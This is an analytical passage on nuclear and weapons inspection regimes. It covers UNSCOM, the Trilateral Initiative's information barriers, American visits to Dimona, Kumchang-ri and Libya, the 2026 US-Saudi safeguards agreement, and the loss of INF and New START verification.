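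In March, Gellman (1999) reported a separate operation in the Washington Post, citing documents and unnamed officials. UNSCOM had cameras at more than 300 Iraqi sites, and in 1996 it began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. The American technicians who built the stations were intelligence operatives, and they hid antennas inside them. The antennas picked up ordinary Iraqi army communications, which had little to do with banned weapons.

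Gellman reported that UNSCOM's leaders had not agreed to this operation. One US official said that Washington "did not want to rely on a multinational body" for its access. Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who had led UNSCOM, doubted the story, because Iraqis kept taking the stations apart and would have noticed anything odd. His successor, Richard Butler, said privately that if it was true, both of them had been "played for suckers".

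By then the inspections had collapsed. UNSCOM left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq refused to let it return. A year later the Security Council replaced it with another commission, UNMOVIC (Ritter 2000, *The Case for Iraq's Qualitative Disarmament*). UNMOVIC's inspectors entered Iraq in late 2002 and left shortly before the invasion in March 2003.

### Whether a neutral inspector helps

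In principle, an outside inspector could remove the trade-off. The inspector would see everything and tell the other states only whether the host was complying, so a rival would learn nothing useful for war. Coe and Vaynman point out that this works only if the monitoring state trusts the inspector to report cheating and the host trusts that nobody will leak its secrets or infiltrate the inspection team.

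In the model, a monitoring state's doubts about the inspectors can lower the effective chance of detection below the 0.6 needed. If inspectors would catch 80 per cent of cheating, but the state thinks they would report only 70 per cent of what they caught, the effective chance is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The host, for its part, gains nothing from the inspectors' neutrality if it expects their findings to reach its enemy.

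UNSCOM was vulnerable to infiltration because it borrowed its experts and much of its equipment from governments. In March 1999 a UN panel recommended using UN employees as inspectors wherever possible, according to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. The IAEA already employs its own inspectors, although a government could still recruit one of them as a spy.

The IAEA's involvement did not remove the trade-off in Iran either. Coe and Vaynman observe that Iran's 2015 nuclear deal provided for close monitoring of reactors and enrichment plants but not of military bases, where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a weapon. Regular access to the bases would have helped an enemy choose targets to attack. The inspectors would have been international, but Iran had reason to fear that the United States would learn what they saw.

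Neutral inspectors can also face a legal problem that inspectors from a rival state don't. The NPT forbids nuclear-weapon states from helping other states acquire nuclear weapons. Russian and American specialists already know how to build a warhead, whereas the IAEA recruits from countries that do not. Its inspectors can therefore be shown less of a warhead than a rival's could.

### The Trilateral Initiative

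In 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began working on this problem together. The two nuclear powers would hand over plutonium and uranium from dismantled weapons, and the IAEA would make sure that neither took any back for military use. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Progress Report on IAEA-US-Russia Trilateral Initiative* (1997) lists Viktor Mikhailov, then Russia's atomic energy minister, as one of the three founders. He had led the Soviet technical team at the 1988 Nevada test.

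The participants considered how much to verify. Shea, in *The Trilateral Initiative*, who ran the IAEA's office for the project, describes four levels:

1. accept only material that no longer held secrets;
2. accept secret forms, such as intact warhead components, without proving that they came from warheads;
3. confirm that an object was a warhead or a particular component;
4. start earlier and watch the warheads come off their missiles.

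They chose the second level because melting down and converting the material first could have taken decades.

Standard IAEA instruments would have revealed too much information. Shea (2001) writes in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* that the three parties examined every possible method and found that all of them could reveal weapon secrets if inspectors saw the raw data. The solution was an information barrier, a combination of shielding and electronics that lets an instrument take a full measurement but shows the inspector only whether the object passed.

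Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001), in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, describe a system in which an operator puts a sealed container into a shielded chamber. One detector measures gamma rays, which show the types of plutonium inside, and another counts neutrons, which help to show how much there is. A computer without a hard drive compares the results with agreed limits. If anyone opens the equipment during a secret measurement, the power cuts out and the data disappear.

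The computer gives a yes-or-no result for whether the container holds plutonium, whether the plutonium is weapons grade, and whether there is more than an agreed amount. Weapons-grade plutonium contains little plutonium-240, so plutonium counted as weapons grade if its ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1.

Russia demonstrated a working version at its Sarov weapons laboratory in June 2009, with a mass limit of 2 kilograms. Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, in *AVNG System Demonstration*, report that the machine gave the right answer for every source they tested, including these:

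| Test source | Plutonium present? | Ratio below 0.1? | More than 2 kg? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 kg, ratio 0.07 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1 kg, ratio 0.07 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1 kg, ratio 0.25 | Yes | No | No |

The machine could show that a useful quantity of weapons material had gone into storage, but it could not show that a container held part of a warhead, because a plain lump of weapons-grade plutonium would also pass all three tests.

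The inspectors also had to trust the machine. The host country would build it and certify that it leaked no secret information, and the IAEA would then need to confirm that its lights showed the true result. Inspectors could test the machine with ordinary plutonium in an "open" mode that displayed all the data, but could not use real warhead parts as samples. Langner and colleagues found that two early prototypes had faults that appeared only in the secret mode, where the operators could not see what was wrong.

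At Sarov the American observers sat in a separate conference room with a telephone and watched each morning's video in the afternoon. To check that the recording was genuine, they gave the Russians unpredictable objects to film, such as an airline baggage tag, and asked the operators by phone to smile and wave at the camera. These checks could not show whether the electronics contained a hidden switch.

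The three parties also had to decide how much missing material would matter. They assumed that a loss of about 1 per cent of the stock could be strategically important. The United States and Russia each planned to dispose of 34 tonnes of plutonium under their separate 2000 agreement, and 1 per cent of that is 340 kilograms. For states without nuclear weapons, the IAEA's significant quantity of plutonium is 8 kilograms. Losing 8 kilograms would hardly affect a country with thousands of warheads, but states held to the stricter standard could reasonably ask why the nuclear powers got an easier standard.

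By November 2001 the United States and Russia were close to settling a model agreement with the IAEA. But the new Bush administration did not support the disarmament programme that included the initiative, and President Putin's government was also less interested than its predecessor. Shea adds that the bilateral plutonium agreement had drawn attention and political support away from the initiative. The two governments told the IAEA about that agreement only when they had nearly finished negotiating it. In 2002 all three parties declared the initiative a success and ended it. Shea later wrote in a conference abstract that the new administrations had decided to "call it a success, and walk away".

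Their final report said no technical problem would prevent the IAEA from doing the job. That was optimistic, since only a year earlier Shea had called checking the equipment the agency's hardest task. The project ended because the two governments lost interest, not because of secrecy, and by then the technical work had narrowed the trade-off considerably. Shea and Rockwood argue in *Nuclear Disarmament* that states could still use the model agreement.

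Researchers are still working on equipment that inspectors can trust. In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) point out that a modern chip has millions of parts too small for X-rays to show, so an inspector cannot rule out hidden functions. They built an information barrier from about 500 ordinary components, such as resistors and transistors, that inspectors could X-ray or take apart.

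The device sends neutrons through an object and counts those that arrive within agreed time windows. Neutrons of different energies arrive at different times, and different types of uranium absorb different energies. The inspector sees only a total on a row of lights and compares it with the total for a genuine item. A foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam changes both totals in the same way, so neither total reveals the design.

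The device distinguished highly enriched uranium from a fake made of depleted uranium. But Kowitt and colleagues tested it on simple plates, not warhead parts, and have not solved the problem of someone tampering with the detector or swapping components before delivery. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) notes that related methods often need specialised hardware and cover only one measurement at a time. Still, parts simple enough for any competent engineer to check would help international inspectors most, because they cannot bring a weapons laboratory's expertise.

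### Conditions that favour each form

The cost models and the trade-off suggest different arrangements for different circumstances.

| Circumstances | Likely arrangement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| States can see the limited items from outside | No inspectors | Warship treaties between the world wars |
| Two rivals, with secrets close to the limited items | Inspection by the parties, with managed access | New START |
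| Many states, most with little to hide | One international inspectorate with standard terms | Comprehensive safeguards agreements |
| Many states, a few with much higher costs | One international inspectorate with special terms, or a recognised inspectorate | Nuclear-weapon states' safeguards offers; Euratom |
| Secrets so close to the limited items that no safe inspection is enough | No agreement until methods improve | Aircraft limits between the world wars |

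Several cases don't fit these explanations well. The cost models would predict a special deal between the United States and Russia, which held most of the world's declared chemical weapons, but their 1990 agreement never took effect. A government worried mainly about secrets would not have pushed, as the United States did, for CORRTEX, a method that brought Soviet technicians to American nuclear test sites. Refusals also come from states without large nuclear programmes, such as Saudi Arabia, which has rejected the Additional Protocol.

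The Trilateral Initiative is the hardest case to explain. The United States and Russia, the two countries with the most nuclear secrets, spent six years preparing to admit an international inspector, although inspecting each other would have been legally easier. They had promised the other NPT members to work towards disarmament, and in 2000 those members asked them to complete the initiative. Inspecting each other would not have shown anyone else that they were keeping the promise. Neither theory includes this motive, whose strength depends on how much a government cares whether outsiders believe it.

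## Whether accepting another inspector weakens the international one

A government that does not want the IAEA at a particular site can sometimes offer to admit another inspector instead. Accepting may be better than having no inspection, but it could harm the IAEA in four ways. The IAEA may never learn what the other inspectors saw. Those inspectors may work under weaker rules, and more countries may then ask for the same rules. States may start picking whichever inspector is least likely to find anything. Finally, the two inspectorates may reach conflicting findings, and each side in a dispute may then quote the one it prefers.

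Euratom and ABACC limit the loss of information by reporting to the IAEA, but American and British teams have sometimes inspected other countries without any arrangement to do so.

### Dimona, 1961–1969

Israel began building a reactor near Dimona in the late 1950s, with French help. American intelligence identified it in 1960, and Israel's prime minister, David Ben-Gurion, said it was for peaceful research. The IAEA had no right to inspect it, because the NPT did not yet exist and neither France nor Israel had asked the agency to do so. President Kennedy therefore wanted Americans to see it.

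Two American scientists visited Dimona in May 1961 and reported that the reactor looked like the peaceful project Israel had described. When Kennedy met Ben-Gurion later that month, he asked whether he could share their findings with other governments, and Ben-Gurion agreed. In September 1962, two Americans who had come to look at the smaller reactor the United States had supplied toured Dimona for about 40 minutes.

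Kennedy wanted two full visits a year. In 1963 he warned Israel that American support was at risk, and the new prime minister, Levi Eshkol, accepted regular visits. But the small teams that went from 1964 to 1969 visited only about once a year. Avner Cohen's *Israel and the Bomb* (1998) describes how the Israelis kept control by insisting that the Americans were visitors and not inspectors, giving them about a day, and usually choosing a Saturday, when most of the staff were at home.

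The teams looked for a plant that could extract plutonium from the reactor's used fuel, which Israel would need to make a bomb this way. They reported no such plant and no sign of weapons work, but there was a plant underground. Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician there, gave photographs of it to the Sunday Times in 1986.

The American government judged the evidence itself, and its agencies disagreed. By the late 1960s the CIA had concluded from other sources that Israel could build nuclear weapons or already had them, while the visiting teams were still finding no sign of weapons work. The 1969 team said it could not guarantee that there was none, because of the limits on what it could see. The visits ended after President Nixon met Prime Minister Golda Meir that September. The IAEA has never inspected Dimona, so it has never been able to confirm or correct the American reports.

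The American visits to Israel's Dimona reactor probably didn't keep the IAEA out, because Israel also refused the Johnson administration's requests to put the reactor under IAEA safeguards. International inspectors in the 1960s checked declared material at agreed points, so they might have missed the underground reprocessing plant too. The visits did damage because Washington told other governments that the reactor was peaceful, and those governments could not see how little the American teams had been able to check.

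### Kumchang-ri, 1999–2000

Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium plants at Yongbyon in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. IAEA inspectors stayed there to monitor the freeze. In August 1998 the New York Times reported that American intelligence had found thousands of workers digging at Kumchang-ri, about 40 kilometres away. Some officials suspected a hidden reactor or plutonium plant.

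North Korea first asked for $300 million to let Americans visit the site. The United States refused to pay for access, but it increased its food aid at about the time the two governments agreed on visits, in March 1999. An American team went in May and found a large, mostly empty complex of tunnels.

The State Department concluded from the results that the site held no plutonium reactor or extraction plant, finished or under construction. It judged the tunnels unsuitable for a reactor and poorly designed for an extraction plant, although North Korea could adapt them for extraction with substantial changes. The department could not rule out that North Korea had intended the site for some other nuclear use. A second team visited in May 2000 and saw no important change.

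North Korea had about nine months between the newspaper report and the first visit, long enough to remove equipment. A reactor or a working extraction plant would have been hard to remove without a trace, so the finding about what was there in 1999 is fairly strong, though the one about what North Korea had planned is much weaker.

The IAEA took no part in the visits and could not confirm the American account later, since North Korea expelled the agency's remaining inspectors in December 2002. But the agency probably would not have seen the tunnels anyway, since North Korea had refused its 1993 request to inspect two suspected waste sites at Yongbyon. The American teams answered a question that might have wrecked the 1994 agreement. The visits also showed North Korea that it could bargain over who inspected and what it got in return.

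### Libya, 2003–04

In March 2003 Libya secretly approached Britain about giving up its programmes for nuclear and chemical weapons. That October the authorities stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and British and American experts visited Libyan sites in October and December. On 19 December Libya announced that it would disarm. The IAEA, which had been applying safeguards there for more than twenty years, learned of the talks only around the time of the announcement.

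The IAEA's Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, went to Libya within days. His first impression was that the country was still years from a bomb, while American officials described the programme as more advanced than they had expected. In January 2004 the two sides met in Vienna and agreed that the IAEA would verify what Libya had done, and the United States and Britain would remove the equipment.

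An American aircraft flew about 25 tonnes of documents and equipment to Tennessee later that month, and a ship carried much more in March. The cargo included nuclear weapon drawings that Libya had obtained from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. The drawings stayed under IAEA seal in the United States.

Evidence that leaves the country before the IAEA has studied it may be lost to the agency. In Libya, IAEA inspectors had time to examine much of the evidence, take samples and interview staff. They established that Libya had secretly imported uranium, acquired centrifuges and separated a very small amount of plutonium. In March 2004 the IAEA's Board found that Libya had broken its safeguards agreement and reported this to the Security Council for information only, because Libya had come forward. In 2008 the IAEA concluded that Libya's account was consistent with the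 agency's own findings and resumed routine checks.

Of the three cases, Libya best supports letting national teams work beside the IAEA, because the IAEA had a legal right to inspect, Libya wanted a clean record, and the American and British governments wanted other countries to believe the result. Even so, both national and international inspectors missed some chemical weapons. After Muammar Gaddafi fell in 2011, the new Libyan government declared mustard gas shells that the old one had hidden from the Americans, the British and the OPCW.

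### Why a national inspector may keep quiet

The American government lacked information about Dimona and also kept some of what it had to itself. Carl Duckett, a senior CIA official, later said that the agency's director told President Johnson in 1968 that Israel had the bomb, and that Johnson ordered him to tell nobody else, including the secretaries of state and defence. The NPT opened for signature that July. Israel never signed it, so the bomb did not break the treaty, but it contradicted what Israel had told Washington.

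Pakistan, also outside the NPT, received similar treatment in the 1980s, when the United States needed its help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. A 1985 law, the Pressler Amendment, cut off American aid unless the president certified each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device. Presidents Reagan and Bush did so through 1989, despite growing evidence from intelligence agencies of a weapons programme. Officials could defend these certificates by reading "possess" narrowly. Bush refused to certify in October 1990, after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan.

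In *Keeping the Bombs in the Basement* (2015), the political scientists Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller argue that these were not simple favours to friends. They find that the United States tried hard to stop the nuclear programmes in Israel, Pakistan and South Africa. When that failed, it pressed for promises not to test weapons or announce them, partly because an open arsenal would push neighbours to build their own.

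*The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (Carnegie and Carson, 2018) argues more generally that exposing a violation helps if governments then punish it. If they can't or won't, exposure shows other governments that cheating is common and often goes unpunished, and frightened neighbours may start cheating too. A government that cares about the rules can therefore have a reason to hide evidence that someone has broken them. That reason is more defensible than alliance politics, but the effect on an international inspectorate is the same.

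A government may want to share intelligence but fear exposing a spy or a satellite's abilities. In *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), Carnegie and Carson examined intelligence that governments gave to the IAEA. They found that governments shared more after the agency improved its protection of secrets, and that there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities afterward. The Cold War ended and safeguards became stricter in the same years, so it is hard to say how much of the drop in suspected facilities came from better secrecy. It is easier to believe that protecting secrets increased sharing, since it removed an obvious reason for silence.

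In the 1980s, Washington publicised weak evidence of Soviet test violations while saying little about much stronger evidence on Pakistan. So the loss of information is partly systematic, because a national inspector will tend to exaggerate what rivals do and understate what friends do. Other governments can't correct for this without evidence of their own.

There are fewer recorded cases of conflicting findings, and they have not always done harm. ElBaradei's disagreement with American officials over Libya ended with the two sides dividing the work. In 2003 the IAEA contradicted the American government by correctly rejecting the documents about Iraqi uranium purchases. A second opinion weakens an inspectorate mainly when governments can choose the answer they want and neither side will show its evidence. At Dimona, the CIA disagreed with the visiting teams, and other countries did not hear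 about it until later.

### A bilateral agreement with international inspectors

Under section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act, American companies can sell a country reactors and fuel only if the two governments have a cooperation agreement. *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard* (Menton, 2026) counts 26 such agreements in force. The United States has required its partners to accept the Additional Protocol since the presidency of George W. Bush, and Argentina and Brazil are the only partners without one. Saudi Arabia refused one for more than a decade.

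Saudi Arabia is an NPT member and has a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Effective 31 December 2024, it gave up the exemption for states with very little nuclear material, according to an IAEA statement published by UNIDIR (2026). It has a finished research reactor without fuel and plans two large power reactors.

Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, Saudi Arabia would follow as soon as possible. A US intelligence assessment of September 2026 concluded that Riyadh had not ruled out nuclear weapons, according to the Cato Institute's *Three Problems with the US-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026).

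The US energy secretary, Chris Wright, and his Saudi counterpart signed a cooperation agreement in July 2026. President Trump sent it to Congress on 24 August, and it appeared as House Document 119-191. A separate bilateral safeguards agreement came with it. The two governments wrote the rules, but the IAEA does the inspecting, unlike at Dimona, so it receives the findings from the start. The dispute is over how much its inspectors are entitled to learn.

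The safeguards agreement applies to "covered sites". Any uranium conversion (the chemical step before enrichment), enrichment, fuel making or reprocessing under the cooperation agreement must take place on such a site, along with the related research. The Arms Control Association (2026), an American group that favours stricter controls, has set out what Saudi Arabia must do:

- It gives the IAEA a list of the covered sites and describes the use and contents of each building.
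- It reports on the making of nuclear equipment related to the agreement, and on nuclear imports from the United States and where they are.
- It provides a ten-year plan for its fuel activities.

The first reports are due within 180 days, and Saudi Arabia must update them every year. The IAEA decides how often to visit. Inspectors may go anywhere on a covered site at short notice to check that the information is correct and complete, and may take environmental samples there.

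Much of this resembles the Additional Protocol, including the notice periods. The main differences concern places that do not fall under the American partnership.

| | Additional Protocol | US-Saudi safeguards agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Places open to inspectors | All nuclear sites, plus mines and other declared places that support the programme | Covered sites only |
| Notice | 24 hours, or 2 hours if inspectors are already on the site | The same |
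| Information | Fuel research, equipment making and mining throughout the country | Activities at covered sites and others related to the US agreement, plus a ten-year fuel plan |
| Undeclared places | The IAEA may ask to take samples; a state that cannot admit inspectors must try to satisfy them by other means | No stated right of access |

If Saudi Arabia opened a workshop to make centrifuge parts without American help, a protocol would oblige it to declare the workshop. The workshop would not be at any site the bilateral agreement covers, and because it would contain no nuclear material, it would not be subject to routine inspection under the comprehensive safeguards agreement. The bilateral agreement probably would not cover uranium mining and milling that Saudi Arabia does alone either.

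If a visit to a covered site leaves a question open, the two governments agree to consult the IAEA immediately about how to resolve it. Under a protocol, the agency deals with the inspected state, but here the United States, whose companies hope to sell the reactors, also takes part. It might press the Saudis for an answer, or it might hold back to avoid embarrassing a customer.

The administration's assessment mentions reports of an undeclared nuclear site near al Uyaynah, on which Saudi Arabia declined to comment. The Arms Control Association says there is no evidence that Saudi Arabia has violated its NPT obligations. But an additional protocol exists partly to let the IAEA inspect such a site. Without one, the agency would have to rely on a special inspection under the comprehensive safeguards agreement, the kind of inspection North Korea refused in 1993.

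### What enrichment adds to the risk

The cooperation agreement starts a two-year joint study. If both governments then agree in writing, enrichment in Saudi Arabia could go up to 5 per cent uranium-235, and the limit could rise to 20 per cent after a further study. The agreement does not oblige the United States to supply enrichment technology.

Enriching uranium to these limits takes most of the work needed to reach the 90 per cent that bomb makers prefer. If a plant starts with natural uranium and discards waste at 0.3 per cent, enriching to 5 per cent takes about two-thirds of that work per kilogram of uranium-235 in the product, and enriching to 20 per cent takes about nine-tenths.

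One plan would have the United States build and run a sealed plant that Saudi staff could not enter. Saudi regulators would still need some information about it, and the IAEA would need a description. If the two governments fell out, Saudi Arabia could seize the plant. *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that if the study comes out against enrichment, Saudi Arabia could pursue it alone or with another country after ten years. A plant built that way would presumably not be a covered site, so the IAEA would inspect its declared uranium under the comprehensive agreement, without the protocol's wider access.

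Wright said there was no near-term reason to bring enrichment to a country without a working reactor. Menton makes the same point against the agreement and calls the enrichment terms gratuitous.

### The case for the agreement and the reply

The administration argues that Saudi Arabia will build a nuclear industry with or without American help. In a November 2025 report to Congress that Davenport obtained (*U.S.-Saudi Deal Said to Loosen Nonproliferation Vows*, 2026), it said that taking part would keep competitors from gaining influence for decades, and that the safeguards agreement would give the IAEA the tools to verify that nobody was diverting nuclear material. No American nuclear material or equipment may go to Saudi Arabia until that agreement is in force. The Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) says the two agreements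 uphold high standards of non-proliferation.

If the alternative was a Saudi programme with Russian or Chinese reactors and no extra checks, the IAEA has gained access. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that opposes the agreement, regards Saudi warnings about producing fuel under only the standard safeguards as an implicit threat to move closer to a bomb. Menton notes that neither Russia nor China has shown much interest in transferring enrichment technology to customers. The alternative to the American offer may therefore have been reactors without enrichment, and if so, the agreement adds a risk as well as extra inspections.

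The Arms Control Association objects that the new checks are meant to detect diversion from known plants, and that Iraq's case in 1991 showed how little such checks reveal about hidden ones. It also wants the government to publish two confidential letters sent to Congress with the agreement, because they may contain the terms on enrichment.

Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, was more positive. In September he called the Additional Protocol the "ideal setup" but said the agency would have very similar powers over sensitive activities (Murphy 2026, *Saudi Arabia preparing to grant IAEA more intrusive powers, Grossi says*). In November he called the result "very satisfactory" and hoped Saudi Arabia might adopt a protocol in future. Reuters' *UN nuclear watchdog chief* notes that he was running for UN secretary-general and needed at least US acquiescence.

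Grossi's comparison is fair for the covered sites, where the notice periods are the same as under a protocol, but it doesn't answer the objection about undeclared places. He also told the Board that the IAEA would have information about, and access to, any Saudi site for enrichment or reprocessing, according to Gulf News' *UN watchdog welcomes safeguards in US-Saudi civilian nuclear agreement*. The bilateral text provides for that information and access only for work under the American agreement. Any other such plant would come under Saudi Arabia's comprehensive agreement, and the IAEA would depend on Saudi Arabia to declare it.

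Just Security, a law and policy forum, described a bilateral arrangement as a possible fallback that could spare Saudi Arabia inspections of sensitive government or cultural places. But it said the arrangement should still let the IAEA investigate undeclared nuclear activities. The final text appears to omit that power.

It is also unclear who will pay. The agreement says the IAEA will recover its costs and that the two governments "may contribute". If they don't, inspections they designed for their own trade could draw on a budget that the agency's other members already struggle to fund.

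The IAEA's Board approved the text on 18 November. Congress had 90 days in session to review the cooperation agreement and could block it only with a joint resolution, which the president could veto. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), published on 3 December, expected the agreement to take effect later that month. Democrats had won both chambers in the November elections, so the next Congress could still obstruct it.

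Trump is another obstacle. The day after the agreement was announced, he said it depended on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel. The text contains no such condition, but White House officials say he still insists on it. AP's *Trump has submitted civil nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia to Congress* (2026) reported that Saudi Arabia wants a clear path to a Palestinian state before it joins, which Israel's prime minister rejects.

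### Whether others will ask for the same terms

The Saudi agreement already contains a lower standard than the United States had asked of its partners for two decades. Claims about its effect on other countries are predictions, and some are better supported than others.

In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, 48 countries that coordinate their nuclear exports, adopted a condition that members should supply enrichment or reprocessing technology only to a country with a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. The condition is not binding. A buyer that does not yet have a protocol can still qualify if it is applying "appropriate safeguards agreements in cooperation with the IAEA", including a regional system, that the IAEA's Board has approved.

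This exception lets Argentina and Brazil qualify through ABACC. Washington could argue that the bilateral agreement fits the same wording, since the IAEA applies the agreement and the Board has approved it. The word "pending" in the rule weakens that argument because it makes the exception a stage on the way to a protocol, and Saudi Arabia has not promised to adopt one. The administration's public assessment of the agreement does not discuss the group's condition.

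If the United States later supplied enrichment technology on this basis, Russia or China could cite its example. The agreement so far authorises only a study, so the group's rule is still intact.

The United Arab Emirates is the country most likely to ask for easier terms next. In 2009 it gave up enrichment and reprocessing and accepted an Additional Protocol in return for American cooperation. Its agreement allows a revision if the United States gives a neighbour easier terms. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) asks whether the Emiratis might seek a similar relaxation and what later buyers would want. The clause makes this prediction more specific than the usual warning about precedents, although the Emirates could use it to demand permission to enrich while keeping their protocol.

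The effect on Iran is harder to judge. Matthew Bunn of Harvard told NPR (*Trump administration signs commercial nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia*, 2026) that Iran was less likely to accept intrusive inspections if Saudi Arabia did not have to. Senator John Barrasso, a Republican, warned that it would be harder to persuade Iran to give up enrichment. Iran has other reasons to refuse, including the war, and it stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021, five years before the Saudi agreement. But the agreement gives Iran a stronger argument in negotiations, because it can ask why a rival that has threatened to build a bomb deserves lighter inspection.

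Argentina and Brazil have done without a protocol since the 1990s, but their exemption did not spread, and 144 other states have brought one into force in that time. Few other states, however, could justify an exemption by citing anything like ABACC, the two countries' joint inspectorate, whereas any country that wants to buy American reactors could ask for the terms Saudi Arabia received. Still, Menton doubts that Washington would accept those terms from a country that also buys from other suppliers, because the extra checks would miss whatever those suppliers built.

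## Which arrangements keep working when relations break down

Any government can stop an inspection by refusing to let the inspectors in, whether they work for another government or an international agency. The United States and Russia no longer inspect each other's missiles, North Korea has expelled IAEA inspectors twice, and Iran has kept them out of its most important nuclear plants since June 2025. The cases differ in what other governments could still learn afterwards and in what it took to bring inspectors back.

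### The end of the INF Treaty

Inspections under the INF Treaty ended long before the treaty did. The right to inspect expired on schedule on 31 May 2001, although satellite monitoring continued, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. The United States had had no right to make INF inspections for thirteen years when it publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729.

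American intelligence officials later described how they thought Russia had hidden the violation. The treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, but allowed states to test missiles meant for ships or aircraft from fixed launchers on land. The officials said Russia first flew the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then a shorter distance from a mobile one, and so obtained a mobile missile with a banned range. Russia replied that the missile could fly only 480 kilometres, and that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned missiles.

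In January 2019 Russia showed foreign officers the canister of its 9M729 missile near Moscow. The Americans stayed away, arguing correctly that nobody could judge a missile's range by looking at it. An inspector would need to know the fuel load or see flight data.

Mayhew and colleagues put much of the blame on the two governments' failure to make full use of the treaty's consultative commission. They advise raising doubts early and in private, before each side commits itself in public. But the United States was reluctant to reveal its intelligence, and a commission of two governments has no tiebreaker. The old inspections might not have settled the matter either, because they covered listed sites and the factory at Votkinsk, and a different company, in Yekaterinburg, had designed the 9M729.

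The United States and Russia both suspended the INF Treaty on 2 February 2019, and it lapsed six months later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019). The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdraws from INF Treaty; Missile Tests to Begin This Month* (2019) concludes that neither country made a serious effort to save it.

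### New START without inspectors

New START stayed in force for almost six years after its inspections stopped, about two-fifths of its life. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, the United States and Russia agreed to suspend the inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia refused to resume them, complaining that Western sanctions and travel restrictions kept its inspectors from working in the United States on equal terms.

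In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. He said Russia would return only if the United States ended its support for Ukraine and brought France and Britain into arms control talks. Russia stopped sending data and notifications on 28 February. The United States withheld its own data from March and its notifications from June, and the joint commission no longer met. Strict reciprocity had made inspection acceptable to both sides, but it now gave each a reason to withhold whatever the other withheld.

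Earlier disputes had not had this effect. The Soviet Union had warned that an American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty would be grounds for leaving START, but Russia stayed when the United States withdrew in 2002 (Arms Control Association, *New START at a Glance*, 2026). New START inspections also continued for six years after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014.

Until the war in Ukraine, the United States and Russia had mostly kept nuclear talks separate from their other disputes. Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, rejected this "compartmentalization" in 2023, and the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* expresses doubt that it can be restored. China suspended nuclear talks with the United States in 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan. Inspections that the parties conduct themselves are especially vulnerable to such disputes, because the government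 that must admit the inspectors is also involved in the dispute.

New START allowed a single extension, which the two presidents used in 2021. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for another year after the treaty ended, without verification. President Trump called it a good idea but never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Russia's foreign minister then told parliament that Russia would respect the limits as long as the United States did (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*).

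Trump wants a new nuclear treaty, and his administration wants it to include China. China says its arsenal is too small for it to join. The leaders of the United States, Russia and China met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) says the same three governments, with Britain and France, have held such a dialogue since 2010 without results. In December there were still no negotiations.

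### What the satellites still show

Without inspections, the United States and Russia can still count most of each other's launchers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* lists missile silos, mobile launchers at their bases, submarines in port and bombers on airfields as things satellites can count, and describes large-scale silo construction as nearly impossible to hide. Satellites are much worse at showing how many warheads a missile carries, which inspectors used to count.

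That gap mattered because Russia was close to the limit. In its last declaration, for September 2022, it reported 1,549 deployed warheads against a ceiling of 1,550, so adding two warheads to one missile would have broken the treaty. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) expressed high confidence that Russia had made no large-scale move above the limits in 2024, but said Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of the year.

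The Federation of American Scientists notes that this judgement rested on national technical means. Two years after the last exchange of data, American analysts could therefore rule out a large breach but not a small one. The State Department conceded that inspections would not have removed all uncertainty. It did not consider Russia's non-compliance a threat to national security.

The uncertainty is likely to grow. Michael Elliott, who represented the US military in the New START negotiations, told the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits?* (2026) that without inspections the range of intelligence estimates will widen and commanders will probably ask for more weapons. The Federation estimates that Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles, without building new silos, and 200 to 300 to its submarine missiles. Satellites might detect the loading, since submarines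 would have to return to port for it, but they would not provide a reliable warhead count.

One proposal, "Cooperative Technical Means", would use satellites for part of the inspectors' work. Each country would open its silo doors when the other's satellite passed overhead, and mark its mobile launchers and bombers so that they could be told apart in satellite images. It might also uncover the front ends of its missiles so that the warheads could be counted. The images could not distinguish warheads from decoys, but the count would set a maximum for the number of warheads.

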